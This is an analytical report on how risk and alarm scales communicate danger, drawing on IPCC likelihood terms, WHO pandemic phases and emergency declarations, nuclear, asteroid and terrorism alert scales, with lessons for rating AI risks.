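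In 2007, for example, the panel projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists could not yet model it well. The panel disclosed the omission, but it had in effect counted a danger of unknown size as zero.

Consensus may add to the problem. An author who expects a worse outcome has to persuade colleagues and then the government delegates who approve the summary. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view, become overconfident in it, and stay too close to earlier estimates. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

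There are some good replies to the charge. Brysse and colleagues also found overestimates, though fewer, and it is hard to tell whether a collection of past errors is a fair sample. Caution can also be a deliberate choice. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that authors can word a finding to reduce either false alarms or missed alarms. But readers usually cannot tell which the authors chose. Readers had the same problem with the famine analysts' ratings that bunched just below the "crisis" line.

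Authors' caution and readers' habits both make probable harms seem less likely. An author writes "likely" where "very likely" was defensible, and readers then move the estimate further towards 50 per cent. For improbable disasters, authors' caution still lowers the estimate, but readers tend to raise it by taking "very unlikely" as more probable than the authors meant.

### Unlikely but severe outcomes

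A range that covers 90 per cent of the probability can leave out the outcome that matters most. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore encourage authors to describe the extremes too, using numbers where possible and words otherwise.

In the Sixth Assessment Report, the panel called such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". The IPCC definition covers outcomes whose probability is low "or not well known", so the panel can report a danger without first establishing how improbable it is. A climate sensitivity above 5°C is one example. An IPCC figure labels values outside the very likely range as low-likelihood outcomes, and shows how the risks would differ between the low, middle and high parts of the range.

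The panel also changed how it reports sea level. For a future with very high emissions, the Sixth Assessment Report gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out, because scientists do not understand some ice-sheet processes well enough. Coastal planners can now see how much those processes might matter. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* says the goal is to preserve both the quantifiable and the unquantifiable uncertainty when others adapt the projections for their own regions.

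Readers can misunderstand a figure reported this way. A newspaper can print 2 metres as the forecast, and an official can treat "low confidence" as permission to ignore the figure. But leaving it out would mislead more people. The panel is still working on such outcomes, and the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) include draft proceedings of a workshop on high-impact events and tipping points.

### The words used for AI

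The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), one of two international assessments of AI that appeared that year, was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Its executive summary says that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", but attaches no probability range to "likely". It also says it is "plausible" that progress by 2030 could slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. The three outcomes cannot all be probable at once, so "plausible" here seems to mean only that nobody can rule any of them out. The report does contain forecasts prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute, which suggests that Bengio, Clare and colleagues are willing to use numbers when someone has collected them.

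The other assessment came in July from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts. The main text has no scale for likelihood or confidence. In the executive summary, the panel writes that AI help with screening scientific literature "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some settings, and that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The experts almost certainly don't consider these two claims equally well supported, but a reader can't tell that from the word "may".

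The UN AI Panel lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs and its use in biological attacks. This works as a confidence scale with only two levels. The panel could soon add more levels, because its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

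### Confidence without a probability

The climate panel can draw on well-tested physics and long records, but AI risks are often too new for its likelihood terms. One example is the probability that someone will use an AI model to cause a pandemic in the next ten years. No such pandemic has happened, so there is no past rate to work from. Nobody knows how many people will try, how much better the models will become or how well defences will work. Forecasters can still offer numbers, and these may be useful. But if one says 0.1 per cent and another says 5 per cent, there is little evidence to show which is right.

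To assign a confidence level, authors only have to establish what studies exist, how good they are and how far experts agree, all of which they can investigate now. They can also rate their confidence in a cause separately from their confidence in its effect. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend this where the cause is uncertain but its consequences, if it happened, would be serious and well understood.

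The UN AI Panel's finding on biological misuse would benefit from this treatment. It describes studies as showing that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents. It then adds that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to deliberate pandemics, "remain poorly understood". That passage combines several claims with very different support. In the climate panel's language, it might read:

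- AI models can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions (*high confidence*).
- This lowers the expertise that a novice needs to develop a biological weapon (*medium confidence*), but by an unknown amount.
- If someone released an engineered pathogen that was deadly and spread easily between people, the harm could be catastrophic (*high confidence*).
- AI has made a deliberate pandemic more probable (*limited evidence, medium agreement*). The authors assign no likelihood.

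These ratings are illustrative, and a team that examined all the studies might change them. Bengio and colleagues report as an established fact that the models can provide such information, which supports high confidence. The evidence for the claim about novices is weaker. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons, but failing to rule out help does not show that the help is large. Bengio and colleagues also find it hard to assess how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still stop people. This difficulty is even greater for the claim about pandemics, which also depends on whether anyone would try.

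A government still could not decide what to do from the rewritten version alone, because the rule for when to raise an alarm needs a probability, and a confidence level is not a substitute. Officials would have to choose a number themselves or decide to act without one as a precaution. But they would know that the main doubt is how much AI helps in practice, and could pay for studies of that.

Ratings for AI would also need a date. The UN AI Panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a confidence level based on last year's models could be out of date before the next annual report.

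## Why did the WHO replace its pandemic phases?

The WHO's influenza scale measured how far a virus had spread, but in 2009 many people took it as a measure of how deadly the virus was. The climate panel keeps probability and confidence on separate scales to prevent a similar confusion.

### Six phases of spread

The WHO drew up its pandemic phases in 1999 and revised them in 2005 and 2009, according to WHO's *The WHO pandemic phases* (2009). They covered only influenza. The 2009 revision kept six phases, so that countries could fit the new advice into their existing plans, but redefined them by events that people could observe:

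| Phase | What had to be true |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has reported a human infection with an influenza virus that circulates in animals |
| 2 | An animal influenza virus has infected people |
| 3 | Such a virus has caused scattered cases or small clusters, but does not pass between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community |
| 4 | The virus passes between people well enough to sustain community outbreaks |
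| 5 | The same virus sustains community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region |
| 6 | It also does so in at least one country in another WHO region |

The WHO divides the world into six regions. A virus could therefore reach the top phase through outbreaks in just three countries, such as Mexico, the United States and Japan.

None of the criteria covers how ill people become. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 would all have been phase 6. In these pandemics, each infected person passed the virus to between 1.3 and 1.8 others on average, but the 1918 pandemic killed 20 to 50 million people, while the other two killed 1 to 4 million each.

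This mattered more because the phases also guided action. The WHO linked phases 1 to 3 with preparation and phases 4 to 6 with response, and many countries wrote plans that followed the global phase. Some governments also had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase 6. A measure of spread therefore triggered decisions that should also depend on severity, such as how much vaccine to buy.

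Leaving severity out was reasonable because nobody can measure it well in the first weeks. Suppose that 100,000 people catch a new virus and 50 die, a death rate of 0.05 per cent. If doctors at first test only the 1,000 patients ill enough to go to hospital, and all 50 deaths are among them, the death rate appears to be 5 per cent, a hundred times too high. Severity also differs between countries, depending on their hospitals and the age of their people. Spread is easier to establish, because a laboratory can confirm that the same virus is present in two places.

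### H1N1 reaches phase 6

In April 2009, laboratories in North America identified a new influenza virus, H1N1, in patients from California and Mexico. Margaret Chan, then the WHO's Director-General, declared it an international health emergency on 25 April, the first such declaration. She raised the pandemic phase from 3 to 4 on 27 April and to 5 on 29 April.

The last step, to phase 6, took six weeks. By late May Japan had hundreds of confirmed cases, many of them in people who had not travelled, so the virus had arguably met the criteria for phase 6. But at the WHO's annual assembly that month, Britain, Japan and other governments asked it to consider severity before declaring phase 6. In effect, they wanted officials to add a second measure to the scale informally, after the outbreak had begun.

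Chan declared phase 6 on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases and 144 deaths. In the same announcement, she called the pandemic moderate and said that the great majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully, often without treatment. The public therefore heard on the same day that the danger was at the top of the scale and that it was moderate. Both statements were correct, because the phase was based on how widely the virus had spread, while "moderate" described how severe the illness was.

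"Mild" was also an incomplete description. By August 2010, when Chan declared the pandemic over, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths. Researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that between 151,700 and 575,400 people had died in the first year. About 80 per cent of those deaths were among people under 65, whereas ordinary influenza mostly kills older people. The risk to a typical patient was low, but the total death toll was not small, so even with a severity scale, the WHO would have had to specify which of these it was measuring.

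### The change of wording

Until early May 2009, a page on the WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". A journalist pointed out that the new virus did not fit this description, and the WHO removed the phrase without announcing or explaining the change.

Critics concluded that the WHO had loosened its criteria for a pandemic so that it could declare one. IP-Watch's *WHO reform mandate pandemic report clear hurdles* (2011) reports that some governments asked whether the declaration had unduly enriched drug companies.

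The accusation that the WHO lowered the bar for declaring a pandemic is mostly wrong. The criteria for phase 6 had never included deaths, and the WHO had finished writing them before anyone identified the virus. H1N1 would have met them whether or not the phrase about deaths stayed on the website. But the critics had reason to be suspicious, because the WHO had told the public for years that a pandemic meant mass death, then deleted those words without announcing it in the week they became inconvenient.

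An explanation would have taken almost no effort. The WHO handled a similar problem better in 2026, when its statement on the Ebola emergency listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. After a second test was negative, WHO staff replaced the sentence and added a dated note with both the old and new wording.

### What the Fineberg committee found

The WHO asked a committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, to review its response. The committee reported its findings in the WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). It opened its full sessions to governments and journalists, and heard from vaccine makers and from critics, including Fiona Godlee, the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, and Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament.

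The committee found no evidence of malfeasance and thought that the WHO had done many things well, but it criticized the phases. It found the structure needlessly complex, with more phases than distinct responses. It also found that the WHO had never given a consistent, measurable account of how severe the pandemic was. The committee argued that governments and families need to know the severity to decide what to do, even if the definition of a pandemic depends only on spread. It recommended fewer phases, a response based on risk, and new measures of severity.

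The disease was mild, which probably made the WHO's errors look worse than they were, since people complained about too much alarm rather than too little. "We were lucky this time," Fineberg wrote in the preface, and the committee concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, a bigger weakness that the mild disease had hidden.

### Four phases and local decisions

The WHO replaced the six phases in interim guidance in 2013. The final version, from 2017, takes account of the lessons of H1N1, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza risk management* (2018). There are now four phases:

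- Interpandemic: the period between pandemics.
- Alert: a new type of influenza has appeared in people, and experts watch it closely.
- Pandemic: the new influenza is spreading around the world.
- Transition: the global risk is falling, and countries can wind down their response.

The global phases are no longer tied to national action, which matters more than how many there are. They describe how a pandemic emerges and spreads but, according to WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness*, are "not linked to actions" by national authorities. Each country assesses its own risk and chooses measures to fit the actual severity, and different parts of a country may act at different times. In June 2009, Phase 6 applied both to Argentina, which was entering winter with the virus already spreading, and to many African countries with no confirmed cases. Under the later guidance, Argentina could have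 opened extra hospital beds while those countries concentrated on testing.

In 2017, the WHO published a separate method for assessing severity. Countries rate how easily the virus passes between people, how seriously ill it makes them, and its impact on hospitals and society. A virus like H1N1, which spread easily but caused mild illness in most patients, can score high on the first measure and low on the second.

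The new phases have no numerical boundaries, so outsiders can hardly show that the WHO has moved too early or too late. They also rely on countries to assess their own risk, which a country with few laboratories may be unable to do. A global trigger at least gave a weak health ministry grounds to ask its finance ministry for money. Still, a trigger that requires the same response to the viruses of 1918 and 2009 is hard to defend.

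### When countries must notify the WHO

The pandemic phases were only ever guidance. The WHO's legal alarm is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which covers all kinds of disease, as well as chemical and radiation hazards.

The process usually starts in the country where something has happened. Health officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event, using a decision instrument in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations. It consists of four questions:

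1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A cluster of unexplained, deadly pneumonia in one city qualifies because it is serious and unusual, even without evidence that it will spread abroad.

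Countries must notify the WHO of even a single case of four diseases, without going through the questions: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS, the severe respiratory disease that spread from China in 2002–2003. For a second group, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always go through the questions but don't always have to notify the WHO.

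This threshold is deliberately low because notification leads to an investigation rather than a public alarm, so a false positive does little harm. But countries fear being punished for honesty. Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)*, point out that South Africa suffered economic losses after it detected the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. The fourth question may add to the problem, since it asks officials to predict the restrictions they hope to avoid.

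### The three criteria for an emergency

The threshold for an international health emergency is higher. By definition, the event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

The Director-General weighs the Emergency Committee's advice, information from the affected country, the scientific evidence and the risk to travel and trade. The Director-General can also go further than the committee advises, as happened with mpox in 2022. The resulting advice to governments, called temporary recommendations, is not binding and lapses after three months unless the Director-General renews it.

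The WHO statement on Ebola in May 2026 goes through the criteria one by one. The Congolese province of Ituri had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. The Director-General called the event extraordinary partly because eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak, and because there was no approved vaccine or treatment for this type of Ebola, the Bundibugyo virus. The second criterion was easier to establish, since two travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo had tested positive in Uganda. For the third, the Director-General cited the need for international help to find out how far the disease had spread and to control it.

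The inference about hidden cases was sound. By 2 July there were 1,406 confirmed cases, according to Global Issues' *Taking the world’s temperature* (2026).

None of the criteria requires a specific number of deaths or probability of a pandemic. The alarm mainly indicates that countries need to act together. *Why the WHO has declared an Ebola emergency* (Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine, 2026) explains that the declaration was meant to strengthen coordination, not to signal an immediate risk to people worldwide. The public could easily miss that. *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* (Anderson, 2026) calls the alarm the WHO's second-highest level of alert and also reports that the committee rated the global risk as "low".

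Polio has been an international health emergency since 2014, even in years with very few cases, because countries could eradicate it by working together and risked losing decades of progress otherwise. It had the same legal status as COVID-19 for more than three years.

### The word "pandemic" in March 2020

The WHO declared COVID-19 an international health emergency on 30 January 2020, the highest alarm then available under international law (WHO, *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm*, 2026). On 11 March, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that COVID-19 could be characterised as a pandemic.

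This second statement had no legal force. The regulations did not define a pandemic or attach any duties to one, and the influenza phases did not apply to a coronavirus. Yet many people remember March as when the WHO raised the alarm. "Pandemic" is an ordinary word with a frightening history, and few people outside public health had heard of a PHEIC. If an organisation gives its formal alarm an obscure name, the public may wait for a more familiar one.

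### One alarm or several?

The Emergency Committee on the new coronavirus split in January 2020 over whether to advise declaring an emergency. Its members asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. With only one level, experts who are worried but unsure have to choose between a full alert and none.

Many scholars drew the same conclusion after the pandemic. Berman and Sharma describe a proposal for three levels:

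- Level 1: a high-risk outbreak in one country that could spread to others.
- Level 2: limited spread in several countries.
- Level 3: large clusters in several countries, with continuing local transmission.

The first level would warn governments before an outbreak became a full emergency, and the famine scale shows how useful lower levels can be. But all three levels measure spread, so the proposal has the same defect as phases 4 to 6. A new virus that caused nothing worse than a cold could reach level 3, while a very deadly outbreak in one country would stay at level 1.

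There are also arguments for a single alarm. It is easy to understand, and it has no intermediate level that governments can treat as a reason to wait for the next one. More levels also give experts more thresholds to stop just short of, as the famine analysts apparently did with "crisis". The WHO can already vary its advice within a single alarm. Five days after the Ebola declaration, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gave separate recommendations for countries at different levels of risk. The risk was "very high" for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, "high" for Uganda and the surrounding region, and "low" elsewhere.

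The case for an earlier, lower alert level seems stronger, provided its criteria cover severity as well as spread. Advice that varies by country helps only after the Director-General has declared an emergency, and the committee's problem in January 2020 was whether to recommend declaring one.

### The "pandemic emergency"

Governments agreed on a second level in June 2024, but they put it above the existing alarm instead of below it. The United States had proposed an "intermediate public health alert" in 2022, and the final amendments left it out. They created the "pandemic emergency", an international health emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

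1. It has, or is at high risk of having, wide geographical spread to and within multiple countries.
2. It exceeds, or is at high risk of exceeding, the capacity of health systems in those countries to respond.
3. It causes, or is at high risk of causing, substantial social or economic disruption, including disruption to international travel and trade.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves all parts of government and society.

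The definition fixes the main fault of phase 6 by requiring more than spread. H1N1 clearly met the first condition in 2009 but probably not the second, because most health systems coped. COVID-19 would almost certainly have met all four conditions by March 2020. The phrase "at high risk" also lets the Director-General act before hospitals are full.

However, the conditions set no numerical thresholds, so reasonable people could disagree about when spread is "wide" or disruption "substantial", and the Director-General will have to decide with little precedent. The new tier also gives experts no new way to warn the world before an event becomes an emergency.

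For now, declaring the higher level changes little. Berman and Sharma find that the amendments' mechanisms are mostly soft, consultative or voluntary. Under the WHO's separate Pandemic Agreement, adopted in 2025, participating manufacturers would have to give the WHO rapid access during a pandemic emergency to a targeted 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them. But in July 2026 governments were still negotiating how this would work, and the agreement cannot take effect until they finish.

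The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them in July 2025, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty, and Italy and Israel also rejected them. The sovereignty argument is weak, since the WHO's recommendations remain advice and no article lets it order a lockdown. But the rejections mean that "pandemic emergency" is not a legal category everywhere, which makes the term less useful as the single worldwide signal governments created it to be.

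By mid-November 2026 the WHO had not declared a pandemic emergency. It had declared one new international health emergency that year, for Ebola. In May it decided that the outbreak did not meet the conditions for a pandemic emergency, and the Director-General reached the same conclusion after the emergency committee met again in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). On 18 November Ebola was still an international health emergency, with 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

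Ebola probably missed the top tier because it did not meet the first condition. Nearly all transmission was in one country, and although Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases, neither had reported a new one since early November. Severity was clearly not the obstacle, since almost half of the confirmed patients had died.

### Saying what a level measures

Another outbreak in 2026 shows how much a ranking depends on the quantity behind it. Passengers on a cruise ship, the *MV Hondius*, caught hantavirus, which usually spreads from rodents. Global Issues gives figures for both outbreaks on 2 July:

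| | Hantavirus | Ebola |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 13 | 1,406 |
| Deaths | 3 | 438 |
| Deaths per 100 cases | 23 | 31 |
| Countries involved | 33 countries and territories traced contacts | 2 had confirmed cases |

Hantavirus ranks far above Ebola by the number of countries that had to respond, but Ebola caused 146 times as many deaths, and the risk to each patient was fairly similar. A single number from 1 to 6 could reflect any of these measures, and readers would have to guess which.

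The simplest remedy is for each level's name to say what it measures. "Widespread, with moderate severity" would have served the public better in June 2009 than "phase 6". US health officials later adopted a framework of this kind for influenza that plots how easily a virus spreads against how ill it makes people.

Besides incidents and capabilities, an AI danger level could be based on how many people use a model. A developer can count users from the first day, much as laboratories could confirm the spread of H1N1, while the harm a model could do is harder to establish. A scale based on user counts would therefore be easier to apply, but it would rank a popular, harmless chatbot above a dangerous model that only a few hundred people can use.

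## What do the nuclear, asteroid and terrorism scales show?

The WHO's influenza phases ranked a virus only by its spread, but officials rate a nuclear accident on three measures and report the highest result. A reactor core that melts inside an intact building can therefore get a high rating even if nobody outside is exposed to radiation.

### Countries rate their own nuclear accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened the experts who developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990. It runs from 0, for events without safety significance, to 7, a "major accident". The rules are in the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), which gives three measures:

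- People and the environment: the doses people received or, in larger accidents, the amount of radioactive material released.
- Barriers and controls: damage inside a plant, such as a melted core.
- Defence in depth: safety systems that failed while others prevented any harm. These events cannot rate above Level 3.

For large accidents, the manual uses the amount released because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even when the accident is grave.

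The designers of the nuclear scale aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below. A single death from radiation is Level 4, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States was Level 5, and Chernobyl in 1986 was Level 7. For releases of radioactive material, the boundaries between Levels 4, 5, 6 and 7 are about 500, 5,000 and 50,000 terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. Raters convert every substance into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. One terabecquerel of caesium-137, for example, counts as 40 terabecquerels of iodine-131.

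An officer from the country concerned, not the IAEA, assigns the rating and posts it within 24 hours if possible. Participation is voluntary. If details are missing, the officer can give a provisional rating and explain any change later. When a large release is possible but has not happened, the provisional rating will probably cover only what has occurred so far. A provisional rating for an accident still in progress is therefore more likely to rise than to fall.

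That happened in Japan after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). According to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011), NISA first divided the disaster into eight events at two Fukushima plants and rated the overall effect on the plants at Level 3. By 18 March it had rated three reactors at the Daiichi plant separately at Level 5. On 12 April it combined them into one event with a provisional rating of Level 7, while a fourth reactor stayed at Level 3, according to NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES rating increased to level 7* (2011).

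The plant had not suddenly got worse. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributes the change to new data on how much radiation had escaped. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) gives two estimates, here in terabecquerels:

| | Fukushima, NISA | Fukushima, Nuclear Safety Commission | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
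| Iodine-131 | 130,000 | 150,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Caesium-137 | 6,100 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Caesium-137, multiplied by 40 | 240,000 | 480,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Total | 370,000 | 630,000 | 5,200,000 |

NISA estimated the release from an analysis of the reactors, and the commission inferred it from radiation measurements. Their totals differ by a factor of 1.7, but even the lower one is seven times the threshold for Level 7. Because the levels are wide, two rough estimates can disagree and still support the same rating. The rating also did not depend on adding the reactors together. If three reactors released 370,000 terabecquerels in total, at least one released more than 120,000, which is Level 7 by itself.

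The top level, 7, has no upper limit, so Fukushima now had the same rating as Chernobyl, and METI had to add that Fukushima's release was only about 10 per cent as large. If the tenfold steps had continued above 7, Chernobyl would have been one or two levels higher.

Japan took a month to rate the accident Level 7. Nothing in the notice suggests that officials held back a higher rating, but a government has obvious reasons not to hurry towards one, and outsiders could not easily tell reluctance from a lack of data. The IAEA played a modest role that day, confirming that NISA had submitted the rating (IAEA, 2011). The delay mattered less than it might have because, under the manual, countries should not base their emergency response on the scale.

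METI published its arithmetic, so anyone with the manual could check that the estimates led to Level 7. Publishing the arithmetic doesn't make the estimates independent, but it is a useful minimum for anyone who rates their own case, including AI companies that rate their own models.

### A probability that rises and then collapses

Astronomers who rate asteroids expect most of their warnings to come to nothing, and the scale they use tells the public so. The International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale, created by Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 1999. It combines the probability of a collision with the energy of the impact, which astronomers estimate from the asteroid's size, density and speed. In short, the levels that NASA lists are:

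| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Effectively no chance of a collision, or an object too small to matter |
| 1–2 | A collision is very or extremely unlikely |
| 3 | At least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction |
| 4 | At least a 1% chance of a collision that could devastate a region |
| 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation (5) or global catastrophe (6 and 7) |
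| 8–10 | A certain collision with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects |

Combining probability and damage in one number has odd results. An asteroid that will certainly destroy a small area is at Level 8, while one that might cause a global catastrophe is at most at Level 7. A small asteroid also stays at Level 3 whether its chance of hitting Earth is 1 per cent or 60 per cent, and jumps to Level 8 only when the collision is certain. Some people propose copying the scale for AI, but they would have to fix these problems.

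The original wording also caused problems. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's asteroid office, complained that the public saw NASA predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day, according to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*. The union's working group therefore rewrote the descriptions. Binzel hoped the new version would "help assuage concerns about doomsday collisions" (Rayl, 2005). The entries for Levels 1 to 4 now say that new observations will probably return the object to Level 0.

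The biggest test of the new wording came with 2024 YR4, an asteroid that a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. For a while it seemed that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The figures below are NASA's:

| Date | Chance of impact |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 28 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
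| 23 February | 0.004% |

The first measurements of an asteroid's position fit many slightly different orbits. On the day of the possible collision, those orbits place the asteroid somewhere along a strip of space, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of the strip that Earth covers. Suppose the strip is 1,000,000 kilometres long and every point on it is equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres across, so the chance is 1.3 per cent. If new observations shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometres and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent, though the asteroid has not changed course. Suppose the next observations shorten the strip to 100,000 kilometres. The chance is then 13 per cent if Earth is still inside the strip and zero if it is not.

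When an asteroid will narrowly miss, its estimated impact probability normally rises and then collapses, because Earth stays inside the shrinking strip of possible positions until near the end. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes how a growing share of the possible orbits led to Earth until new observations ruled out nearly all of them. For most new asteroids, astronomers rule out an impact much sooner, and the asteroids never make the news. In Smithsonian Magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat*, Binzel says that the asteroid either hits or misses, and any probability in between describes only the astronomers' uncertainty.

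*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that NASA's specialists expected the estimated chance of impact to rise. One predicted in January that it would probably reach 1 per cent by late February or early March. Another wrote on 22 January that it could reach 4 or 5 per cent "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". The published description of Level 3 mentions the likely fall but not the rise that may come first, and journalists kept asking why the number was changing. Printing such a forecast beside each estimate would have helped.

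Borzych considers the public messaging generally successful and most of the coverage unsensational. That is plausible, but Borzych was working for the NASA office that coordinated the messaging, and the review covered news articles rather than what readers understood. The review does record one bad error, in which a newspaper redrew an amateur's fairly accurate map of where the asteroid might land to include countries that were not on the original.

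The procedure behind the ratings has two features that the nuclear scale lacks. First, three centres in the United States and Italy calculate the probability of impact separately. At the peak on 18 February, their estimates were 3.1, 2.8 and 2.3 per cent, so readers could see how far the experts differed. Second, the procedure has a rule for ending an alarm. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of impact, and another notice if the chance falls back below 1 per cent. It sent its first real warning on 29 January and closed the case on 24 February with its *Final Notification* (2025).

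The asteroid also met the guideline for space agencies to begin planning a mission against it, but they chose to wait until about the end of April, when they would have more data. The delay mattered little because they had almost eight years left. Waiting for more data would be a poor rule for a danger that could arrive within weeks.

Astronomers at a NASA infrared telescope in Hawaii could have studied the asteroid until 2 January, but they did not learn in time that it had reached Level 1. NASA and its partners have since tested automatic alerts at that level. Level 1 gives the public no cause for concern, but specialists can use it to see where they need better evidence while they can still collect it.

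### Terrorism warnings that could not come down

The US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. It had five levels: low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) and severe (red). Yellow meant a "significant" risk of attack and orange meant a "high" risk, with no probability or other number to distinguish them.

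The government published four broad criteria. Officials had to consider whether information about a threat was credible, whether other sources confirmed it, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how grave the consequences could be. But the criteria had no cut-offs, and the Department of Homeland Security had not written down how it applied them. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, says officials described the analysis as "inherently judgmental and subjective". The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* adds that the department never explained the sources and quality of its intelligence. Outsiders therefore could not check a rating or work out what would have to change for it to fall.

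Between March 2002 and January 2008, the level never fell below yellow. The department raised it to orange seven times, and to red once, for three days in August 2006, after a plot to bomb flights from Britain was discovered. Most of the announcements named no likely target. The clearest exception was in August 2004, when the department identified financial institutions in New York, Washington and New Jersey, but that alert lasted more than three months. By April 2011 the level had still never been green or blue. The country had been at yellow, and aviation at orange, for nearly five years, according to The Washington Times (2011).

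A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 concluded that the level "more easily moves up than comes down" (quoted in Security Debrief). Incentives probably explain much of this. An official who lowered the level to blue a week before an attack would have taken the blame, while few people would have noticed another month at yellow. Intelligence could also never prove that nobody was planning an attack.

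Much of the cost of a false alarm also fell on people other than those who decided to raise the alert. The US Conference of Mayors surveyed 145 cities and put their extra security costs during heightened alerts at $70 million a week. At that rate, the 20-day orange alert of February 2003 would have cost about $200 million. GAO warned that such estimates used weak methods, so the total is uncertain, but the cities' police worked the overtime. If the people who decide ignore the cost of a false alarm, the formula for when to raise an alert gives a cut-off of zero, so any threat justifies one.

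GAO also sent questionnaires to federal agencies and states to study how three orange alerts in 2003 changed their behaviour. Most federal agencies already operated at high security and added few new measures. Some had kept measures from earlier alerts as routine, so later alerts changed less. The measures that states took varied widely, and states said they rarely received specific information about the threat. Sixteen of 24 agencies and 15 of 40 states learned of at least one alert from the media before the department told them. The police chief of Portland, Maine, told senators that the official notice reached him eight hours after he heard the news on CNN.

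The Congressional Research Service offers only anecdotes about how the public responded. Some schools cancelled trips to Washington, for instance, and Philadelphia's mayor kept open a street beside Independence Hall that the Secretary of Homeland Security had advised closing. Tom Ridge, then the secretary, said in June 2003 that the department was worried about the system's credibility.

The task force proposed three levels instead of five, with "guarded" as the normal state, and wanted the government to tell the public after each alert what had happened to the threat. Janet Napolitano, a later secretary, abolished the colours altogether in April 2011, saying they had lost their use. The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, had two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a more pressing one. It displayed no level when no alert was in force, so officials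 could end a warning without declaring the country safe.

Each alert also has an end date, which City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System* calls a "sunset provision". The department can extend an alert if it has new information or if the threat changes significantly. Otherwise the alert expires without anyone having to act, whereas under the colour system an official had to lower the level.

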